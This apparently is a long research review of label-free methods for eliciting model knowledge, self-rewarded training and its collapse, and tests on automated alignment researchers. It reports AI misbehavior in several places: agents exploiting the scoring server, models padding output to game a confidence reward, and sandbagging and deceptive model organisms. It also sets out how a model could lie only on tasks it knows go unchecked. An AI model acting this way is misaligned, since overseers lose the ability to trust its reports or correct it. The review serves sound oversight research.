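The researchers used bootstrapping instead of ICM, which is slower. For comparison, they also tested random probes, as well as prompts and probes that used correct labels for the hard task. They read activations from the layer where CCS did best on ordinary math problems. A real overseer would need some correct answers to choose the layer this way.

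**Features more salient than truth.** Each math problem in this test came with a correct and an incorrect solution. In one version, the researchers added to the prompt that a professor had given one of the two answers, which they picked at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the researchers instead gave one solution unusual punctuation, and within 2 when they changed its tense. They suggest that the professor's opinion did more harm because it is more salient to the model.

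Other tests used distractions that were already in the data. One dataset contains political statements from a fact-checking website, labeled for factual accuracy and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. When the prompt named political leaning, every method mainly sorted the statements by leaning. All except the ensembles of PCA directions still did so when the prompt named factual correctness.

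The results were similar for comments from news sites. Canavan and colleagues prompted for sexually explicit comments, but every method except bootstrapped prompting produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

These results are stronger evidence than the Alice experiments, because nobody had planted the misleading feature. They also show that naming the concept often isn't enough. A small model may do poorly on the political statements partly because it knows little about whether they are accurate, but that doesn't explain the poor results on explicit comments, which are usually easy to recognize.

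An overseer looking for rare misbehavior will have mostly examples of good behavior to train on, and perhaps no failures at all. This is a particular problem for methods that, like CCS, normalize activations by subtracting the average of the "Yes" statements and the average of the "No" statements separately. If every claim in the training set is correct, every "Yes" statement is true and every "No" statement is false, so the subtraction should remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between "Yes" and "No".

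On math problems, CCS and PCA got significantly worse when all the training solutions were correct. But when all the solutions were incorrect, which should cause the same problem, both methods did at least about as well as with balanced data. Canavan and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it.

They also tried a more realistic task, telling safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. GPT-4o mini had produced most of the commands in an earlier experiment, either doing a system administrator's job honestly or doing it while also trying to download and run a dummy malware file. The researchers scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

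When 99% or all of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model, and the imbalance couldn't affect it because it learned from statements about numbers. With the smaller model it reached only 0.67, although CCS could reach about 0.75 with that model when half of the training sequences were malicious.

Canavan and colleagues attribute the low scores on balanced data partly to other salient features, such as sequence length. A method could beat chance on the dataset just by recognizing the style of a weaker model, which had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

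**Questions the model can't answer.** Some questions are too hard for a model or have no factual answer, and a good method should be unsure about them. The researchers mixed math solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms, and used the 70-billion-parameter model. Ideally, a method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and opinions something in between. To measure this, they calculated

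Relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

Here G is the set of scores for math solutions and P the set for political opinions. Var is the variance, which measures how spread out a set of scores is, and μ is the average. Suppose half of the math solutions score 1 and the other half −1, so that their variance is 1 and their average 0:

| Scores for political opinions | What the method is doing | Relative confidence |
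| --- | --- | --- |
| All 0 | Staying unsure about opinions | 100% |
| Half 1, half −1 | Treating opinions as facts | 50% |
| All 3 | Separating politics from math | 18% |

Every method without labels for the hard task scored below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the math. CCS partly learned to separate politics from math. Bootstrapped prompting eventually classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. A probe trained with correct labels for the math and a target of 0.5 for opinions worked well, so the model's activations contained the information needed.

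### Ensembles and easy labels

Canavan and colleagues hoped that one of two ideas would solve these problems. The first was ensembling, which means combining many directions instead of relying on one. Even if the most salient concept in a dataset is the wrong one, the right one may be among the next hundred.

They tried two ways to combine the probes. Consensus weighting adds probes one at a time and reverses any probe that disagrees with the existing group on at least half of the examples, so that the probes don't cancel each other out. Easy-label weighting gives each probe a weight proportional to exp[(AUROC − 0.5) / 0.1], where AUROC is the probe's score on the easy examples. A probe that scores 0.9 has about 20 times the weight of one that scores 0.6.

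Ensembles of PCA directions were the only methods to avoid the political trap on the fact-checking data, but they fell into the corresponding trap on the news comments. Making every probe's scores equally spread out, so that no probe could dominate, did not help, and it made the ensembles worse on the math problems with the professor's opinion.

The second idea was to combine unlabeled data with easy labels, either by using the labels to weight an ensemble, as above, or by training one probe on a mixed loss, which is a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard examples and a supervised loss on the easy ones. The unlabeled data should direct the probe to concepts that matter in the hard task, and the easy labels should exclude the wrong ones.

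The mixed loss was not among the exceptions in any of these tests. It followed political leaning on the fact-checking data and toxicity on the news comments, and it was overconfident about political opinions. On the command sequences with few or no malicious examples, it scored at most 0.75 with the larger model, while the easy-to-hard probe, which uses only easy labels, scored 0.87. Adding an unlabeled signal therefore made the result worse in one of the situations where overseers would most want help.

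A likely reason for the failures on salient features is that the easy labels didn't separate truth from those features. Statements about which number is larger have no political leaning, so a probe can label them all correctly and still sort political statements by party. Easy examples that separate truth from politics might work better, but the overseer would first have to know that politics was the problem.

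The study doesn't test weak-to-strong training or finetuning, which produced some of ICM's best results. It also doesn't test models that deliberately interfere with elicitation, or consistency rules more sophisticated than those in CCS and bootstrapping. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would mix school math with political opinions in practice, and that the contrast between the two may have caused some of the failures. Their results are good evidence against trusting simple prompts and probes on unfamiliar data, but weaker evidence about label-free training as a whole.

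### Failure that nobody notices

In all these experiments, the researchers could see the failures because they had the correct answers. Canavan and colleagues call a failure that nobody can see a silent failure. Overseers use label-free methods for tasks nobody can label, so they can't measure whether the methods work. If an overseer uses one to look for AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice, and it finds none, either there were no violations or the method was sorting cases by something other than whether they broke the law.

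Checking a sample by hand can lead an overseer to choose the wrong method. Suppose people can answer 80% of a set of hard questions correctly. A human simulator would agree with them every time, while a method that had found the truth would agree only 80% of the time. An overseer who compared both methods with human answers would therefore choose the simulator.

A low loss is weak evidence that a method has found the truth, because the wrong concept can have a low loss too. Agreement between methods isn't much stronger evidence, because different methods can make the same mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would, and that inserting the word "Banana" into prompts could mislead both.

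Disagreement among probes is more useful. When almost half of the CCS probes answered as the anti-capitalist Alice would, an overseer who trained many probes could have seen that they fell into two groups, but not which group was right. When the prompt stated Alice's opinion outright, the probes no longer split, so the overseer would not have had this warning.

Overseers can also test a method by planting distractions themselves. If they add a professor's opinion at random and the method's answers follow it, they can tell, without knowing any of the correct answers, that the method is unreliable. The test works only for distractions they think of. In a discussion of *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, one reader worried that developers would patch a method just enough to pass the latest benchmark. One of the researchers replied that a technique that solved 90% of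 the problem across realistic stress tests, including new ones built by other people, would be worth using wherever a 90% solution helps.

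## Whether the signals survive optimization and deception

An unlabeled signal may be accurate when researchers first measure it and become unreliable later. If developers train a model heavily to satisfy the signal, the model may learn to do so without being right. A model with aims of its own may also give consistent false answers on purpose. Researchers have studied the first problem in detail since 2025, mostly by training models on mathematics. They have much less evidence on the second because they have no known example of a capable model that became deceptive on its own, which they would need to test their methods.

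### Training a model on its own confidence

Models usually learn mathematical reasoning by trial and error. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, kept this procedure but rewarded the model's confidence instead of correct answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every token in its vocabulary a probability. Their reward, self-certainty, is

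self-certainty = average over the solution's tokens of KL(U ‖ p)

Here p is the model's set of probabilities for the next token, U gives every token the same probability, and KL is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Self-certainty is zero when p equals U, and it rises as the model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens.

The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family before and after training on 7,500 mathematics problems.

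| What the training rewarded | School math (GSM8K) | Competition math (MATH500) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Agreement with the model's most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

Training a model on its self-certainty improved its mathematics about three quarters as much as training on correct answers did, and only self-certainty also improved its code. A smaller model scored 0.2% on school math before training, largely because it responded to chat-style questions with repetitive nonsense, and 71.1% afterward. It is unlikely to have learned that much arithmetic from its own confidence, which suggests that some of the gains from self-certainty come from learning how to present an answer.

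Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, used a similar reward based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 35,000 math problems and 25,000 coding problems without answers. The results were comparable to, and sometimes better than, those of standard reinforcement learning with labels for all 60,000. However, they chose when to stop training by checking a validation set, which normally requires some correct answers. The gains in mathematics were smaller on a Llama model, and the method didn't help on a task about individual people's values, where a model's confidence is a poor guide to what someone else thinks.

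### How long the gains last

Results depend heavily on when training stops. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 17,398 difficult math problems, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Its accuracy on separate tests at first rose about as fast as that of a model trained with correct answers. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps, at 75% of the other model's final performance, and then collapsed. By the end, the model responded to every question with an almost random string of tokens followed by nearly the same final answer.

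A model rewarded for agreeing with itself can earn the full reward by always giving the same answer. When the model began to do this, its reward rose suddenly and its accuracy fell, so an overseer who watched only the reward would have thought that training was going well. The one useful warning sign was that the model's probabilities moved sharply away from those of the original model at the same time, which an overseer can measure without labels.

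He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared five unlabeled rewards in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* and found that performance rose and then fell with all of them. They tuned the training settings for each reward, but even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of a whole solution led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. The entropy rewards led to repetition. Performance declined more slowly with self-certainty and majority voting.

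He and colleagues explain the pattern as "sharpening", in which training makes whatever the model already prefers more likely. For majority voting, suppose p is the probability that the model gives its most common answer to a question. If each round of training went as far as the reward justified, the new probability would be

p′ = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

where k is greater than 1 and depends on how strongly the developers penalize changes to the model. If k is 2, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 57%, 73% and 84% in three rounds, and to more than 99% after ten. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, but in the same direction. The correctness of the answer doesn't appear in the formula. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, using an entropy reward, training changed whether its preferred answer was correct in only three cases.

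### Why shared errors are worse than frequent ones

Training can improve a model's answers to problems it had been getting wrong, which would be hard to explain if training only made existing answers more likely. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that this happens because training on one problem also changes the model's answers to others. Each training step combines the changes from a batch of problems, often hundreds, and a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the resulting change in the model's answer to it. Correct labels tend to change the model in similar ways, so their effects add up, while the effects of wrong labels mostly cancel out if the wrong labels have nothing in common.

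To test this, they gave a small model wrong labels on purpose and measured whether a training step still pointed in the same direction as it would with correct labels. A score of 1 means the same direction, 0 means an unrelated one, and a negative score means that training makes the model worse. (Scores slightly above 1 are sampling error.)

| Share of labels that are wrong | Errors made at random | Errors that depend on the length of the solution |
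| --- | --- | --- |
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Majority voting scored 0.997, so its mistakes behaved like random ones. An ordinary reward model, which was systematically biased toward certain kinds of answer, scored 0.982. The difference is small for one step, but it can add up over the many steps of reinforcement learning.

These results come from mathematics, where a model's wrong answers to different problems usually have little in common. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail where errors are shared, as with popular misconceptions. If so, label-free training is weakest against the same mistakes that consistency checks miss. Even in mathematics, majority voting gave a good direction at each training step but improved the model less than correct answers did. After 20 steps, training with majority voting had raised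 the accuracy of a model's majority answer on a standard test from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training with correct answers had raised it to 84.5%.

Shared tendencies may also explain why majority voting can fail with more training data, even though more data normally makes training safer. In 600-step runs, He and colleagues found that majority voting was stable with 128 problems or fewer but consistently went wrong with 512 or more. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains this as a race between two effects of training. Training makes the model surer of its separate answer to each problem, but this takes longer when there are more problems. Meanwhile, every problem reinforces any tendency that affects all of them, such as a slight preference for the answer "0". The answers stay different if the model becomes sure of them before the shared tendency takes over; otherwise,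 they all become the same.

In a simplified mathematical model with two possible answers per problem, collapse begins at about

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

problems. Here δ is the initial size of the shared tendency, λ is how strongly it affects each problem, and G is larger when the model starts out less sure. Suppose δ is 0.01, λ is 0.1, and the model gives its preferred answers a probability of 62%, which makes G about 0.51. Training then collapses with more than about 900 problems. If λ is 0.2, the limit is about 220. If the model starts out more than 79% sure of every answer, the shared tendency dies away and there is no collapse.

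Ding tested the idea on a small neural network. Removing the shared tendency prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. But forecasts of which training runs would collapse, based on the network's initial state, were right no more often than a forecast that every run would. The theory therefore explains the failure better than it predicts when the failure will occur. The theory is still discouraging for overseers, who would want to train on many problems that the model finds hard.

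### Rewards that hold up better

A developer with a small set of correct answers can stop training near peak accuracy, as Shafayat and colleagues suggest. This is a simple remedy if the labeled questions resemble the hard ones. With labels only for easy questions, the developer might miss a collapse that began on the hard ones.

Another remedy is to make the reward harder to satisfy with a bad answer. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes training with rephrased versions of the questions. The accuracy of the model's chosen answers fell sharply during training with simple majority voting but remained stable with this method. Rephrasing should help against answers that depend on a question's exact wording, but not against mistakes that persist when the question is rephrased.

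Updating the reward as the model changes also seems to help, at least for a while. When Zhao and colleagues measured confidence with a fixed copy of the original model, the model being trained learned to raise its score by adding irrelevant material, and its accuracy collapsed near step 100. Measuring confidence with the current model prevented this. Developers who train an assistant against a fixed reward model, as Wen's team did with ICM, should therefore watch for the same exploitation. But updating the reward does not always prevent collapse, since the majority-vote rewards that collapsed in the longer experiments were also updated at every step.

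The model's earlier training seems to matter more than any of these choices. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that rewards computed without labels improved Qwen models in mathematics and science, which their pretraining had covered well, but not on puzzles about graphs. Llama models didn't benefit in any of the three. A small Llama model did benefit after more pretraining on mathematics and further training on worked solutions. The worked solutions were essential, so in this case the label-free method depended on good examples from outside.

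He et al. got better long-term results from training a model on its own checks of its solutions than on its confidence in them. The task was to combine given numbers to reach a target, which is hard to do but easy to check. The accuracy of the model's checks dropped around step 200, as it learned to exploit them, but then recovered, and its real performance kept rising. This is encouraging for tasks where checking is much easier than solving. Many of those tasks don't need label-free supervision, though, because a program can do the checking.

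### The leap of faith

In all these experiments, the model went wrong because training pushed it toward a bad reward. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike worries that a model might instead choose when to go wrong. Overseers can test a training method on questions they can check, but then have to trust it on the rest. Leike expects a superhuman model to understand when overseers are relying on the method without being able to check its results, which would make this "a particularly natural point for models to turn on us".

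This is worse than an ordinary failure to generalize. If a model is just bad at hard tasks, there is no reason for it to fail only on the tasks nobody checks, so overseers can learn something about its failures from the ones they do check. Suppose a model does 1,000 tasks and lies about 20 of them, and experts spend months checking 50 tasks chosen at random. If the model can't tell which tasks they will check, the experts have nearly a two-in-three chance of finding at least one lie. If it can tell, it may lie only about the other tasks, and the experts will find nothing however carefully they work.

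Leike wrote this about weak-to-strong training, but it applies equally to label-free methods, which researchers also have to test on questions with known answers. Burns avoided the problem in his essay by assuming that the model doesn't try to hide what it represents.

Some researchers hope that label-free methods will be part of the solution. A model usually has to keep track of the truth to lie well, so an unsupervised probe might expose a lie without anyone having to know the facts. But the probe would have to distinguish the model's own view from human opinion, which is difficult, and keep working even if training gives the model an incentive to hide its knowledge.

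### Models trained to deceive or underperform

Researchers test methods for catching dishonesty on "model organisms", models that they deliberately train to misbehave. The clearest label-free result comes from Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, who adapted a method called peer prediction from economics. It rewards an answer for helping to predict what others will answer. Several models answer the same question, and a separate "expert" model, which can be much weaker, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after seeing another's:

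score = log P(answer B, given answer A) − log P(answer B)

If seeing answer A raises the expert's estimate for answer B from 20% to 50%, A scores log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. If it lowers the estimate to 10%, A scores about −0.69. The idea is that a true answer helps the expert predict other true answers, whereas a lie tends to mislead the expert about what the honest models will say.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over answers with low ones, without using known correct answers. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well. In separate tests on models told to deceive, such judges did worse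 than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the expert's size.

The weak point is that the training answers came from four copies of the Llama model, only one of which had instructions to deceive. An overseer of superhuman models might have only copies of one system, all with the same reason to lie. The method's mathematical guarantees cover a model that deceives alone, but not models that collude. Nothing suggests that the model in the experiment was trying to protect its dishonesty from further training, so the result is also closer to undoing a bad habit than to exposing deliberate concealment.

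Other studies look at sandbagging, in which a model performs worse than it can. Researchers often test this with a "password-locked" model, trained to answer correctly when the prompt contains a password and incorrectly otherwise. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that supplying the start of such a model's response partly restores the hidden ability. This requires no password, correct examples or further training, so an overseer could do it without labels.

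The implications are less clear for a model that developed its own reason to underperform. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports some success in bringing out the abilities of password-locked models by training them, but warns that they may be easier cases than models that sandbag because of goals that emerged in training or because of their own reasoning. The study covered ten models and one team of investigators, too few to estimate how often sandbagging would go unnoticed. Some of its more promising techniques, including probes, were tried only after the investigators knew which models were sandbagging.

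*Did you lie?* (2026) builds 13 models with more elaborate secrets to test lie detectors. One, for example, avoids giving help that could increase animal suffering, such as meat recipes, but denies avoiding it when asked. All 13 discuss their hidden behavior openly in their written reasoning, which a model seriously trying to hide something might not do. The study leaves the harder test, training models against the detectors, to later work.

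Models that censor certain topics are a more natural test, because nobody built them for research on lie detection. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), asking the same model to classify its own response detected falsehoods well. This method also needs no labels. But it works because the model will contradict itself when asked. Training a model to avoid some subjects is different from giving it a goal that depends on people believing it.

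### Which uses each threat damages most

Optimization damages an unlabeled signal most when developers use it as a reward in long training runs, because the model has thousands of opportunities to find where the signal and the truth differ. Experiments by Shrivastava's team suggest that labels are less vulnerable to this when a developer produces them once and trains on them briefly. A consistency check that developers keep out of training is safer still.

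Deception is most dangerous where overseers treat a lack of warning signs as proof of safety. A test on questions that nobody can answer is the worst case, because a capable model may know that a consistent lie will pass. Training a model on labels it produces for itself is also risky, because the model could introduce errors that serve its aims and training would reinforce them. Using the signal to find mistakes in human labels is less risky, because people can review the cases where the model disagrees with the labels.

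A contradiction remains good evidence of an error under both optimization and deception. Reading a model's internal states is harder to assess. It is the only one of these uses that might expose a perfectly consistent lie, but success on models that make little effort to hide is weak evidence that it would work on models that try to.

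## What automated researchers did with label-free signals

In April 2026, Anthropic tested a small version of the automated alignment researcher that Leike and Sutskever had proposed in 2023. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on an open research problem, how to train a strong model with only a weaker model's labels. The agents proposed ideas, wrote code and ran experiments. Several of the best methods they found relied on label-free signals, including a CCS probe. But the agents could score a method against the correct answers at any time, and overseers of superhuman work would not have those answers.

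### Nine agents and a score

The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The researchers prepared three tasks, each with one test set similar to the training data and another that was harder or came from a different source.

| Task | Training data and similar test | Second test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat: which of two replies is better? | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
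| Math: is this solution correct? | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions |
| Code: is this program correct? | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

The agents did their main work on the chat task. The researchers reserved the other two tasks for later tests, because the agents kept finding shortcuts on them that used neither the teacher's labels nor the student's knowledge.

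For comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods: training on all the weak labels, training on only the confident ones, unsupervised elicitation, and training the student to write critiques that help the teacher. Their best PGR on the chat task was 0.23, meaning they recovered 23% of the gap between the teacher and a student trained on correct answers. Unsupervised elicitation alone therefore scored no higher than 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing.

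A blog post, *takes on automating alignment*, suggests that people could have beaten the agents by running the same number of experiments. That is plausible, since the agents' 800 hours are more than twice the 336 hours that two people have in a week. But the agents cost $22 an hour, and much of the point of automating research is to run many cheap experiments.

Humans also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Agents without these suggestions soon settled on similar ideas, and their best PGR was a little under three times the human PGR.

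### A method built around CCS

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail. The highest-scoring of these reached a PGR of 0.93 and relies heavily on swapping, which means showing the student the same two replies in both orders. A student that picks reply A when it comes first should also pick it when it comes second.

| Step | What the method does | Labels it uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
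| 1 | Fits a CCS probe to each layer of the student, using swapped pairs, and keeps the probe with the lowest loss | None |
| 2 | Decides which end of the probe means "better" by checking which agrees with the teacher more often | Weak labels, for one choice |
| 3 | Gives each training example a weight that depends on whether the probe and the teacher agree | Weak labels |
| 4 | Trains the student once on the weighted examples | Weak labels |
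| 5 | Adjusts the student so that its answers are confident and survive swapping | None |
| 6 | Repeats all this from 16 random starting points and averages the answers, leaving out the most extreme | None |

An overseer could run the first two steps without knowing any correct answers, but the CCS probes that Canavan and colleagues tested required some.

In step 3, if the probe and the teacher agree on an example, its weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so the weight is the lower confidence multiplied by a small number. Suppose the probe's confidence is 0.9, the teacher's is 0.7 and the small number is 0.1. The weight is then 0.9 if they agree and 0.07 if they disagree, so the student is trained on the example about 13 times as often if they agree.

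Step 5 is the most unusual part. The method makes a small random change to some of the student's weights, tries the opposite change as well, and scores both on 200 examples without labels. It then moves the weights toward whichever version scored better, and repeats. The score for one example is

score = (1 − |p − (1 − q)|) × |2p − 1|

Here p is the probability the student gives to "A is better" when A comes first, and q is the probability it gives to "B is better" when B comes first. The first factor rewards consistency and the second rewards confidence, as the two terms of the CCS loss do.

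| Student's behavior | p | q | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefers A in both orders | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| Prefers B in both orders | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| Prefers whichever reply comes first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| Is undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

This score guards against one collapse that researchers have seen in label-free training, where a model gives the same answer to everything. A student that always picks the first reply scores badly. But a student that always picks the longer reply could score as well as one that picks the better reply, because swapping the order of the replies doesn't change their length. So the weak labels have to steer the student toward quality in steps 2 to 4, before the unlabeled score takes over.

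### Correcting the teacher's labels

Another of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, uses label-free signals to correct the weak labels. It prompts the untrained student to pick the better reply, using several wordings of the prompt and showing the replies in both orders. The answers give a first guess for each example and a measure of how much that guess varies with the prompt.

The method then estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, such as those where the teacher is unsure or where the student's guesses are steady. It has no correct answers to count errors with, so it looks for the error rates that best explain the weak labels, given the student's guesses. Finally it combines guess and label by Bayes' rule. If the student gives A a probability of s, and the teacher picks B and is right with probability r, then

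P(A is better) = s(1 − r) / [s(1 − r) + (1 − s)r]

Suppose the student gives A a probability of 80%. The teacher's vote for B then has very different effects, depending on how reliable the teacher seems to be:

| Teacher's estimated reliability | Combined probability that A is better |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 80% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 90% | 31% |

(The agents' version uses separate error rates for the two possible answers.) The student trains on these combined probabilities, and its new answers then help to re-estimate the teacher's errors. The method runs this cycle twice. It trains the student only on labels, whereas the CCS-based method ends by rewarding the student directly for consistency. The label-correcting method also depends more on the student's answers, while the CCS-based method starts from the student's activations.

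A third method scored 0.75 by keeping only the half of the examples whose weak labels best fitted the student's internal representation, for instance because similar examples had the same label. Several strong methods therefore used label-free signals. Wen and colleagues report that the agents usually tested the parts of a method separately and removed those that didn't help, so the CCS probe and the swapping score probably contributed something.

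It is harder to say how much the label-free signals contributed, because a fourth method reached 0.68 without any signal from the student. It trains first on the half of the weak labels that the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. This method closely resembles one of the baselines that the human researchers tuned, none of which scored above 0.23. I suspect a good part of the agents' lead came from being able to try and score so many variations.

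### New tasks and a larger model

The researchers next applied two of the agents' methods to math and code, adjusting the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code. The second-best reached 0.75 on math but worsened performance on code. That method relied heavily on the answers the student gave before training, which were much weaker on code than on math.

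The best method did impressively well on math, given that the agents developed it on chat replies. But on the code task, one method worked moderately well and the other made the student worse, and an overseer without correct answers for that task could not have measured either effect.

The researchers also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data about which chat replies people find helpful. The best version improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this method the agents' most effective, but the technical post identifies it as the one that scored 0.78.

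Wen and colleagues attribute this to the model's first guesses. When they made the base model choose between "A" and "B", its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Under the formula above, if the student gives A only 52% and a teacher who is right 70% of the time picks B, the combined probability of B is 68%, so the student learns almost exactly the teacher's label. The researchers suspect that they failed to draw out the model's knowledge, and that letting it reason before choosing might have worked better. They tried only this idea at production scale, so the result is weak evidence about the CCS-based method.

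### What the agents would lose without a score

The researchers removed all the correct labels from the agents' workspaces. To test a method, an agent sent its predictions to a server, which compared them with the correct answers and returned the PGR. The agents could do this as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge made the test set "essentially" a validation set. The agents sometimes exploited the scoring in ways that none of the researchers had predicted, instead of solving the problem, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

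Even honest use of the score greatly helped the agents choose which ideas to develop and which settings to use. They could also use it to decide when to stop training, which matters for steps like the swapping score because training on a model's own consistency often helps at first and then does damage. The label-free steps in the table run without correct answers, but the agents needed correct answers to find out that those steps, in that order, make a good method.

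*AgentSSL* (Lin, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing what happens when agents lack a reliable score. In the experiment, AI agents wrote programs that learn to classify images from a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. The experiment covered six datasets, each with two amounts of labeled data. Judged by true accuracy, the agents' best program beat the best existing method in eight of these twelve settings, once by nearly 22 percentage points.

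The agents were much worse at recognizing their best programs. When they chose by a statistic that needs no labels, the program they picked was 2 to 24 points less accurate than the best one they had written, and about 11 points less accurate on average. Holding back a few labeled examples for testing was no more reliable. It sometimes picked a program as good as the best, but in one setting its pick was 47 points less accurate. Choosing among the existing methods without labels was also difficult, so the problem isn't specific to programs written by AI.

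Better agents may not solve this. Lin and colleagues point out that the gap between the best program an agent writes and the one it picks can grow as it writes more programs. They had more success when they set aside some labels for choosing a program. On two of the six datasets, training on half of the labels and choosing with the other half usually raised accuracy, by up to 26 points, compared with training on all of them and choosing without labels. On the other four, it lowered accuracy, usually by a few points. Overseers with few trustworthy labels might therefore do well to save some for choosing between label-free methods.

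### Ten failures with benchmarks

Anthropic's second study of automated researchers, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), covered only problems that already had a score. It had teams of Claude Opus 4.8 agents train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, flattering the user and revealing private information.

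The researchers measured each failure with three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that a method closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving only on the easy benchmarks.

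For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved results on a benchmark they had never seen. When the agents had only one benchmark to work with, their methods did not generalize this way. The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each but couldn't test and revise their proposals. On all seven failures these people addressed, the agents found a better method, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, partly because the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so benefits from luck.

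The rules forbade the agents from imitating a stronger model. About three quarters of their methods used training examples that the target model had written itself. The methods resemble label-free training in that respect, but benchmarks determined which of them counted as an improvement. The study also cites recent work in which consistency training reinforced a model's existing misaligned tendencies. For this reason, one trial required the agent to reduce all ten failures together.

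In that trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The result was scored by an automated audit, in which AI models invent scenarios and judge the target's behavior. After about 60 hours, the early Opus 4.8 scored 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Sonnet 5 had used only about 2,400 training examples.

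Agents improve what the score covers but can make models worse in other ways. The blog version of the study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that the chosen methods made models worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods passed the researchers' check for lost abilities because it reliably detected only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

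### Research that nobody can score

Chen and colleagues give safety as one reason for choosing failures that have benchmarks, citing Bowkis and colleagues' argument that automating other alignment research is riskier. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge; people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even if they can't define one. The dangerous tasks are those that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding what an honesty test on today's models implies about a more capable successor.

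People make mistakes on such tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI system's mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval leaves the errors that reviewers miss, and some of these may be errors no person would make, so reviewers won't think to look for them. For example, an agent might give a test for scheming a file name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. Reviewers would also have far more work to read, and might eventually face arguments they can't follow.

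In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Physicists believed for decades that light travels through an "ether", until experiments led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't count on this, because an error may only be exposed when a misaligned model is released. They also warn that agents may later replace human metrics such as PGR with their own, and that a hidden flaw in a metric invented by agents would affect all the research that relies on it.

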